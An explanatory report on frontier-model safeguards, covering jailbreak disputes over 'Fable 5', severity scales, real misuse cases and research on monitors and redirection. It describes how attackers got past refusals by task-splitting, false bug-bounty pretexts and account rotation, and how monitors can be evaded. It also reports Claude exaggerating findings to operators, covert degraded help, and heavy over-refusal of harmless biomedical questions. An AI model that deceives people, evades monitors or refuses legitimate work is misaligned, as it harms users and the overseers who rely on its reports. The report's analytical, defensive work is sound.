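Claims that someone had jailbroken Fable 5 appeared within days of its release. One AI researcher posted what he presented as a jailbreak, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that he had only coaxed the model into continuing after its conversational refusals, and that the separate classifiers still worked. Anthropic considers something a true jailbreak only if it gets past those core safeguards and yields meaningful help with something highly dangerous. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) judged the model against its purpose of preventing cyberattacks and wrote that users had bypassed the restriction within days.

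Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found the jailbreak that mattered to the government. It got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too.

On June 12, three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the letter. The order was the first known use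 of export controls for this purpose, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

CNAS writes that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it a potential narrow jailbreak, supported only by "verbal evidence". Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* that the company, in its statement on the suspension, said its safeguards aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive. By that standard, a narrow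 jailbreak was to be expected, and the company did not consider it a failure that justified a shutdown.

On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that Mythos 5 was still limited to the approved US organisations. The government was evidently more willing to let known users have a model with fewer safeguards than to let unknown users have the more restricted one.

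### What the jailbreak gave its users

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and tested other models on the same vulnerabilities. It reports that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify them. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and involved only routine defensive work.

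The claim about vulnerabilities is plausible, because Opus 4.8 reproduced known flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own benchmarks. The exploit is more surprising, because Opus 4.8 rarely succeeded in writing one for Firefox. If Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit in Amazon's report, that exploit was presumably much easier to write than one for Firefox.

Anthropic's comparison covers only what the researchers obtained. A technique that produced easy exploits might also produce hard ones for someone who kept using it, and testing weaker models on the easy ones can't rule that out. Anthropic's post doesn't describe the flaws or the test procedure in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the comparison.

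The description "routine defensive" also fits poorly with Anthropic's own rules. The company classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but exploit development as high-risk. It says it blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can build on public reports of flaws. Under these rules, the classifiers should have stopped the single demonstration, however easy it was.

Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that had issued the order, but its assessment reached the public through Anthropic.

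Anthropic is probably right that the reported outputs gave attackers little help. If so, the suspension withheld little from them, since they could have used other models, including a Chinese one. But while it lasted, the suspension prevented anyone from using the same technique to look for harder flaws. When officials issued the order on June 12, they had no public comparison with weaker models, so caution was easier to defend than it would have been two weeks later.

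### The UK testers' jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute had also broken Fable 5's safeguards, according to the system card, which CNAS cites. Within hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak for single exchanges, and within days they had extended it to long, multi-step tasks. Yet on June 30 Anthropic wrote that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

The two statements are compatible because a jailbreak can be extended either to longer tasks or to more kinds of request. CNAS says the institute extended its jailbreak to longer tasks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal only if it unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, so a method that carried one kind of attack from start to finish would not qualify. CNAS doesn't say how many kinds of request the institute's jailbreak covered, so it may have been narrow or only just short of universal.

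The distinction is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for weapons. A weapons project needs many different answers, but a thief who wants a hospital's records may need only one working exploit, so a narrow jailbreak that lasts through a long task could be enough. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker, but whether it does depends on how much else the attacker needs.

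The system card describes the cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. A few hours of work by some of the world's most practised testers is consistent with that, since few people have their skills, but it shows that the safeguards alone would not stop a group with such skills.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports a broader test, which used automated attacks and 7,826 harmful requests, most of them unrelated to hacking. It found that 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, but this does not rule out serious jailbreaks below that level.

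### The cost to programmers

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This figure applies only to that technique. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. According to The Decoder, users had complained before the suspension that the model was too restrictive.

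By Anthropic's own account, the classifier added little security. It stops Fable 5 from giving help that weaker models also give, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse, but a determined user who wanted only what the Amazon researchers obtained would still have several models to choose from. The classifier also interrupts programmers doing ordinary work on Fable 5 more often.

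### The cost to medicine and biology

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured how the biology safeguards affected responses to harmless questions. The team, led from the University of Georgia, gave eight sets of standard medical and biological questions to Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5. They scored every answer against a fixed key and counted refusals separately from mistakes.

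| Questions | Number | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease diagnosis | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| Images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| Findings of research papers | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Specialist exams, text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams, images | 400 | 8.0% |
| Radiology images (two sets) | 429 | 0% |

Fable 5 refused 28% of the questions across all eight sets. The other models refused almost none, except that Opus 4.8 refused 7% of one radiology set.

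Many of the refused questions were easy. On the licensing exam, Fable 5 got 258 questions wrong or refused them, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. Its refusals clustered in basic science subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology. When it answered, it was right 96.6% of the time.

In the rare-disease task, the model had to suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms. The researchers suspected that their prompt, which told the model it was assisting a specialist, had triggered the refusals. They repeated the 1,115 refused cases in plainer words, but Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of them, so simple rewording was a poor workaround for legitimate users.

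The type of disease seemed to matter more than the wording. Fable 5 refused nearly every case in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. It refused much less often in another collection, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute their breakdown by collection to the original prompt, but the counts match those for the plainer prompt. The contrast between the collections is still clear, though not every case followed it. Of three patients with Marfan syndrome, Fable 5 answered two and refused one.

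The table overstates the effect of these refusals on app users, because the researchers used the API, where a blocked request fails by default. They saw no sign of fallback and thought this contradicted Anthropic's documentation, but the system card describes this behaviour for the API. In the app, blocked questions would have gone to Opus 4.8, which got 95.0% of the licensing exam right, so a student revising for that exam would have lost very little. The loss could be larger on the specialist exams with images, where Fable 5 was right on 80.2% of the questions it answered and Opus 4.8 on 62.3% of the full set.

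Anthropic has said that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger its safeguards. Okonkwo and colleagues found much higher rates and could not tell whether the biology classifier was acting far outside its stated scope or an undisclosed safeguard was responsible. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic's average covers sessions on every subject, whereas every question in the study was biomedical. For example, if one session in ten concerned biology or medicine, and 28% of those triggered a block, those blocked sessions would make up 2.8% of all sessions.

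The first explanation became much more likely in August, when Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Mowshowitz had made a similar case in June, arguing that the alternative to a Fable 5 that fell back to Opus 4.8 about 5% of the time was to use Opus 4.8 all the time. That is a good argument for most customers, but it hardly applies to developers whose requests fail outright or to researchers whose whole subject the classifier blocks.

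The study's figures describe the classifier before the August update, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. If the cut applied evenly, refusals on the licensing exam would fall from 17.4% to about 2.6%, but Anthropic ran its tests on its own products, not on the exam questions. Blocked requests now go to a newer model, Opus 5.

Fable 5 still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Dangerous and useful work can look alike. For example, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic again checks the person, this time through a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards, so researchers who pass no longer need a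 workaround.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 lasted more than two weeks partly because the government and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

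The level comes from the sum of scores on four axes:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score requires output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts.
2. Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
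3. Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and skill an attacker who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score.

A finding with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example when no fix will be available soon.

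Because of the first axis, a jailbreak for finding Log4Shell would score zero now that every scanner detects the flaw. By the same logic, the Amazon finding would probably be CJS-0, since Anthropic says that every model it tested could write the same exploit. But a technique tried only on easy flaws will score zero even if it would also have worked on hard ones, so the score is useful only if someone has tested the limits of what the jailbreak can do. The choice of comparison models also affects the score, and a company defending its product has a reason to look for rivals that can do the same.

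A few days before Anthropic outlined its proposal, CNAS suggested an overlapping set of four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked help is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it covers | Breadth | Universality |
| Whether it works in long tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponisation | Partly diffusion |
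| How many people can get the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition, because the UK institute's jailbreak became more dangerous when it began to work in long tasks, even if it covered no new kinds of request. Anthropic's scale would reflect that change only indirectly, through the quality of the output or the effort an attack took. The company recognises the danger of long tasks, since it weighted its cyber classifiers' training data towards them. However, CNAS gives no rule for combining its axes into one score, so two officials could use the axes and still disagree about whether to act.

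The larger difference is who scores jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft is a standard for companies to apply, and Anthropic promises to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let officials test new models and safeguards before release. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. The government would then choose a response based on that assessment, ranging from a patch to identity checks or a shutdown. In June, Anthropic published its comparison with other models only after Fable 5 had been offline for more than two weeks. Under the CNAS procedure, the two agencies would have made that comparison before the government decided whether to suspend the model.

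## Forbidden work hidden in permitted requests

The jailbreaks behind the Fable 5 dispute came from researchers. Attackers have also used Claude against real targets, often with requests that Anthropic's rules would allow if the sender were honest.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

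Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers disguised their purpose as defensive security testing and split the work into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. But Claude often exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its findings.

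The attack lasted long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had stolen data and apparently passed its access to other teams, and closing its Claude accounts could not undo either. Anthropic later improved its cyber classifiers and began building systems to detect such attacks earlier.

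### Doubts about Anthropic's account

The public account of GTG-1002 rests on Anthropic's own records. The company named no victims and gave no evidence for blaming China. It also left out technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would have let other security teams look for the same intruders.

After Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, an X user quoted by The National (2026) complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". One anonymous post is weak evidence, but the complaint fits the 2025 report better than the 2026 one, which includes technical traces for many of its cases.

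Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since it sells AI and recommends it for cyber defence. But it was admitting that its own product had carried out most of a break-in.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided up the work to calculate it. Claude could have done most of the tasks without doing the most difficult ones, and people had built the system that directed it. The figure also doesn't measure uplift. The group relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, and Anthropic did not estimate how many of the intrusions the group could have managed without Claude.

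### A hacker who argued with Claude

The first evidence of a later case came from outside Anthropic. In February 2026, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) puts the theft at 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

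The hacker claimed to be seeking a bug bounty, a reward many organisations offer for finding security flaws, but also asked Claude to hide the activity. Claude objected that "in legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions". The hacker then stopped arguing and gave it detailed, prepared instructions, which got past its safeguards. Claude still refused occasionally, but it carried out thousands of commands on government networks. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the campaign took more than 1,000 prompts.

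When Claude ran into problems, the hacker turned to ChatGPT. Gambit says ChatGPT advised the hacker on moving through the networks and on the risk of detection, while OpenAI says its models refused the attempts that broke its policies. Both could be true if the hacker also asked questions that appeared to follow the rules.

Anthropic confirmed that someone had kept probing Claude until a jailbreak worked, but the size of the theft is less certain. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to seek attention. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied having been breached. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) lists at least nine public bodies as victims, while Paganini lists ten and a financial institution.

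Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which suggests the company had not found the hacker first. Gambit had come across the conversations while searching for public traces of recent attacks.

### Why a single request can look harmless

A company's security team may scan its network, test passwords and copy a database in the same week, and a thief who has broken in may do the same. A filter can't tell from any single request which of them sent it.

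*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives examples that don't involve hacking. Fraudsters applying for remote jobs under false identities asked chatbots to draft cover letters and answer interview questions. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Refusing such requests would also turn away many honest job seekers and people who want to use fireworks legally.

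Several requests from the same person can be more revealing. Suppose that a certain kind of request is *L* times as common among attackers as among other users, and that someone makes *k* independent requests of this kind. Then

odds that the user is an attacker = odds before any request × *L*ᵏ

If one user in 10,000 is an attacker and *L* is 5, a single request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker to about one in 2,000. Refusing at that point would stop about 2,000 harmless users for each attacker. Six such requests raise the chance to about 61%.

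However, a professional security tester's requests are not independent. The job requires all six, so the last five add little information. Looking at more requests helps most when the user has no ordinary reason to combine them.

### Measuring what task-splitting yields

Brown and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from task-splitting, using a set of questions they first circulated in June 2025 and have since tried on GPT-5. Their simulated attacker has a weak model that refuses nothing and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. They define uplift as

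uplift = share of tasks completed by attacking the strong model − share the weak model completes alone

This requires questions that the weak model can't answer and the strong model refuses to answer. Existing collections were unsuitable because weak models could solve many of the questions and safety-trained models answered others without refusing. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading set on hazardous subjects.

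The researchers had a model write 4,800 harder and more dangerous variants. They kept 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer, then narrowed those to 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused. Removing the questions that weak models could answer left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly. "Best jailbreak" is the most successful of four methods, and "task-splitting" is the researchers' improved version.

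| Model attacked | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Task-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted the jailbreaks far better than the other models did, but its refusals protected much less against task-splitting. It answered 48.3% of the smaller questions, compared with about 1% of the originals. Splitting worked less well than a jailbreak on Gemini, which answered most questions when asked directly.

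The gain is smaller than it first appears from the GPT-5 row. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the weak model did little better than that. The uplift from GPT-5 was therefore about 25 percentage points. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the small differences between the two methods on Claude are meaningless, but GPT-5's gap of 32 points is too large to be due to chance.

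When a strong model was willing to answer a question, it did worse if it received the question in pieces rather than whole. A refusal can therefore make the help worse even when the attacker gets around it, as in Anthropic's small trial with a jailbroken model. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than building a weapon, and the researchers counted an answer as right when the three strong models agreed on it.

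### Monitoring the user instead of the request

The same researchers tested whether a filter could recognise the pieces of a split task. They measured its AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Llama Guard, a classifier that anyone can download, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. Training it on examples of each attack raised its scores to 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the pieces.

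Brown and colleagues then tried judging each user's history. A monitor that reads only a user's most recent requests fails if the attacker asks enough harmless questions, because the suspicious requests are then no longer among the recent ones. They therefore built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and gives them to a language model to judge together. If the model classifies the user as harmful, the system denies all the user's further requests.

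The benefit depended on the judging model. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger general-purpose model. Attackers could still greatly increase false alarms by mixing in many harmless requests.

A monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would be hard to use for automatic bans. If the scores of attackers and harmless users follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor set to flag 1% of harmless users would catch about 21% of attackers. Among a million users, 100 of them attackers, it would flag about 10,000 harmless people and 21 attackers. The same monitor, set to catch 80% of attackers, would flag about a quarter of harmless users.

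Those rates are too pessimistic for a general chatbot, because the harmless users in the test asked questions derived from a collection on hazardous subjects. People who ask about recipes would be much easier to identify as harmless. The test is a better guide to what biologists and security professionals would face.

A monitor also has to link requests that come from the same person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several that would make per-user monitoring unreliable. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking political organisations with stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid account. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners, so a monitor could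 have attributed the attacks to the owners.

A monitor that collects the 30 most suspicious-looking requests could also miss an attack in which every request looks routine. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The group GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score, even though its techniques resembled those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its system let Claude link one stage of an attack to the next with little human help. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing ways to detect these chains of actions.

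### When the defender asks for the same thing

Many of the requests that attackers divide their work into are also what defenders need. A company could refuse everything on a topic such as software exploits, but this would turn away people who repair the flaws. Linder and colleagues propose grading each cybersecurity request on five properties instead:

1. Offensive action contribution is how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying.
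2. Offensive risk is the harm that the attack could do.
3. Technical complexity is how much expertise the answer contains. Simple answers add little to what an attacker could find with a search engine.
4. Defensive benefit is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
5. Expected frequency is how often legitimate users make such a request.

The first three determine the danger of answering, which is roughly the increase in an attacker's chance of success multiplied by the harm. The last two estimate the value to defenders, which adds up over everyone who asks. Linder and colleagues treat danger and value differently because a few skilled attackers cause most of the harm from hacking, while the benefits are spread over many ordinary users.

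The paper illustrates the first property with a user who wants help with a private piece of software. Checking it for common security flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more, and finding other people's systems and running the exploits against them is nearly the whole attack. All three requests fall under the same topic, so a rule based on topic would either block the harmless check or allow the harmful requests too.

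The grades also don't depend on the user's stated purpose. Three models accepted or refused the cloud-storage request depending on its preamble. The request was to find files of passwords, copy them and delete the activity logs. Security experts found that fulfilling it would accomplish a meaningful part of an attack, with moderate risk and limited defensive benefit, and that legitimate users would seldom ask for it. In the Mexican case, Claude likewise objected to what the hacker wanted done to the logs.

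The grades are expert judgements, and each company would have to decide how much danger to accept for a given benefit. Anthropic makes a similar but coarser trade-off when it sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into categories. Neither approach would have done much to stop GTG-1002, whose individual jobs looked like ordinary security work. The hospital engineer would still need verified access.

### The privacy cost of remembering requests

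A model can refuse a request based on the current conversation alone, and the company doesn't need to keep that conversation afterwards. A monitor that compares conversations has to store some of what every user writes, because the company doesn't know in advance which users will be attackers.

The monitor that Brown and colleagues tested would keep only the 30 worst-looking requests from each person. For a crime novelist, those might all be about poisons and explosives, without the chapters that explain them. A leak or a court order could expose the list, and an employee who reviewed it might misjudge the novelist.

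To stop people from returning under new accounts, a provider would need even more information. Brown and colleagues assume that a provider can connect all of a user's requests to one stable account. In practice, that could mean checking identity documents, which would make it harder for anyone to ask a sensitive question anonymously. Their tests did not measure how many people would then stop asking such questions.

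Anthropic's 2026 report shows how much its investigators can learn about users. They linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for attack drones and found that eight contained only ordinary freelance work. In an investigation of Chinese-speaking hackers, they established that two were undergraduates and that one was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations. They had good reasons to examine both groups, but the same methods would reveal just as much about someone a monitor had flagged by mistake.

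### Which measures stopped anyone

The disclosed cases allow a rough comparison between refusals and the detection and bans that came later.

| Case | Effect of refusals | Effect of detection and bans |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Too few to prevent the attack | Ended its use of the banned accounts after a handful of intrusions |
| Mexican government | Made the hacker change approach | Apparently came after most or all of the theft |
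| Iranian malware developer | Blocked nine in ten openly malicious requests, but were less consistent once the work was split | Closed the accounts after the developer had built working tools |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Blocked many requests | Closed the accounts, but the group kept a simulation tool that works offline |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | None reported | Ended help with design, but not the surveillance system itself |
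| Commercial surveillance of social media users | None reported | Closed the account while the project was still a pilot |

Anthropic reports no case in which a refusal made one of these users give up, but some refusals limited what they got. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator continued the operation using claims from anonymous sources instead.

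Other refusals failed when users kept trying. Claude declined to write a report for a Chinese user whom Anthropic linked to state security work, but after more prompting it produced guidance on suppressing dissent that named ten private citizens as targets. An operator of fake social media accounts in Malaysia got past refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building the same system.

These cases can't show how often refusals work, because Anthropic chose the most notable operations it had found, and someone who gives up after a refusal leaves little to investigate. This selection also makes detection look more reliable than it is, since an attacker nobody noticed can't appear in a report. Even so, the cases support one of the critics' claims, that a refusal alone seldom stops someone who has already invested a lot in a project.

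Bans were more effective at cutting off particular accounts. The clearest example of a ban that came early enough to matter is the surveillance pilot, where Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages had reached real targets, though the vendor could have continued with another model. In Mali, the ban came too late because the consultant had already used Claude to build a system that ran on local models.

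The cases also suggest that attackers have had less success with the most heavily guarded models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period covered, and Anthropic could count only what it detected.

Speed matters more for bans than for refusals because refusals take effect before the model helps. One criminal group used Claude to go from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes days can't prevent a theft like that, although it may protect the next victim. The weapons developers in Yemen needed much longer. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

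## Conversations in which the user and the model want different things

Claude neither fully helped nor flatly refused the hacker who attacked Mexican government systems. In conversations like this, the user seeks one outcome while the model's answers lead towards another. This can happen without the model wanting anything, because its training and the company's instructions are enough to steer its answers.

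Companies increasingly use redirection, which moves a conversation away from the user's stated goal, in place of flat refusal.

### Four forms of redirection

If a man asks a model for a message that will trick his elderly uncle into sending him money, the model could redirect him in four ways.

| Form | What the model does | Whether he can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open disagreement | Argues that he shouldn't deceive his uncle | Yes |
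| Substituted goal | Writes an honest request for a loan | Yes, if he compares it with his request |
| Partial help | Explains in general why people fall for such tricks, but writes no message | Usually, though he may not know what is missing |
| Quietly worse help | Writes a message that looks finished but is unconvincing | Only if he can judge the message or tries it out |

Partial help is easy to notice when the model lists what it has left out. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a less open version, in which the model gives a vague or incomplete answer without saying it is refusing. They say this creates an "illusion of compliance".

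The hardest response to notice is when a model quietly gives worse help, and how long it goes unnoticed depends on the task. A hacker can run a faulty exploit and see it fail within minutes, while a novice following faulty laboratory instructions might lose weeks. Giving worse help would therefore work best against people with little expertise, but it would also mislead honest users whose requests looked suspicious. Anthropic's abandoned plan for people using Fable 5 to develop rival models would have worked similarly.

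People also have trouble noticing when a model loses their goal by accident. Coscia, Guo and colleagues write in *OnGoal* (2025) that users often can't see how a long conversation goes wrong. They built a chat interface that tracks the user's goals and tested it on a writing task with 20 people, who needed less time and effort than with an ordinary chat interface.

### Ten turns of opposite pressure

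Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tested what happens when an assistant and a user push towards different values. The assistants were open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Another model, Gemma, played the user.

The ten scenarios covered two conflicts between values. Five set independence against security, as when someone considers leaving a stable job for a freer but riskier one. The other five set concern for everyone against power, as when a manager can spend a budget on their own department or on the whole organisation. Each conversation lasted ten turns.

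In some conversations neither side had instructions to favour a value, and in others only the user did. In the rest, the researchers also steered the assistant, towards either the user's value or the opposite one. They used four steering methods. The simplest was a written instruction placed before the conversation. A second method added reminders whenever a separate model judged that the assistant was drifting. The other two changed the assistant's activations directly, one by a fixed amount and one by an amount that varied with the model's current state. This gives

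3 models × 10 scenarios × (3 arrangements without steering + 4 with steering × 4 methods) = 570 configurations

The researchers ran each one five times. To score the assistant's values, they trained a probe to estimate from the model's activations how strongly a text expresses each of ten values. They then compared the two values in conflict:

*A*ₜ = score for the first value at turn *t* − score for the second value at turn *t*

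A positive *A*ₜ means the assistant leans towards the first value. Without steering, all three models leaned towards independence over security and, more weakly, towards concern for everyone over power.

When only the user promoted a value, the assistant usually moved toward it. This reversed the model's weaker leaning but not its stronger one. When the assistant's instructions and the user promoted opposing values, the value the model already favoured had the higher average score in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made little difference whether the instructions or the user promoted that value.

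Some effects faded quickly, which the averages don't show. In one set of conversations about independence and security, the assistant had a written instruction to favour independence while the user argued for security. Qwen's score was 2.10 at the first turn, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the second and stayed in that range. If its later scores averaged 0.25, the first turn accounts for almost half of the ten-turn average. The simulated user had not yet argued for anything at that turn, because the researchers had written the opening message. The smaller Llama model showed no such decline.

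In another case, the smaller Llama model's instruction and the user both favoured power. The model's answers did too for the first few turns, but by the seventh they had drifted back to its original leaning, concern for everyone.

Changing the activations directly had longer-lasting effects but sometimes made the text incoherent. When the researchers used the fixed method to steer the smaller Llama model towards security, its answers became repetitive loops and their coherence fell from about 93 to about 28 out of 100.

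If content restrictions work the same way, a company should be wary of relying on an instruction that goes against what the model learned in training. The model might follow the instruction in a one-answer test but stop following it after several more answers. The experiment is only indirect evidence about content restrictions, because each conflict was between two respectable values and no user wanted anything harmful. Commercial models are also trained extensively not to help with weapons, which might produce a much stronger leaning than a general preference for independence.

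The measurements have weaknesses too. The three models are small by current standards, and nobody checked the probe's scores for these conversations against human judgement. The probe was particularly poor at measuring how much a model valued power. For Qwen, its scores for power correlated with the labels at only 0.24, compared with 0.60 for concern for everyone. Most importantly, the study measured the assistant's values, and its simulated user had no life outside the conversation, so it can't show whether a real person would have kept the stable job or left it.

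### Losing a goal by accident

A model can also move away from a user's goal because it loses track of what the user needs. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 490 conversations with a simulated user who reacted to each answer. A model passed if its final answer met criteria set in advance.

| Challenge | Average pass rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Remember and update explicit constraints | 92% | 87–96% |
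| Combine constraints given at different times | 57% | 49–79% |
| Put a firm rule above a preference | 57% | 48–73% |
| Notice that an earlier decision no longer holds (goal shift) | 25% | 11–54% |
| Notice that a project has outgrown its limits (scope creep) | 25% | 10–44% |

In one scope-creep conversation, a beginner wants a spreadsheet to track stock. Over several turns, the user adds barcode scanning, links to shop tills, several locations and demand forecasts, then asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The model should say that this has become a large software project and that the timetable is unrealistic. The tested model recognised the project's complexity but provided the plan anyway.

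To pass the last two challenges, a model often had to pause the work or redirect the user, but most models went along with the latest request instead. A model that remembered constraints well could still fail this way. The model listed as OAI-5.5 passed 96% of the conversations about explicit constraints but only 12% of those involving a goal shift.

The same weakness might help a determined user who starts with an innocent project and expands it gradually. But Chen and colleagues did not test forbidden projects, and a model might detect weapons more readily than unrealistic timetables.

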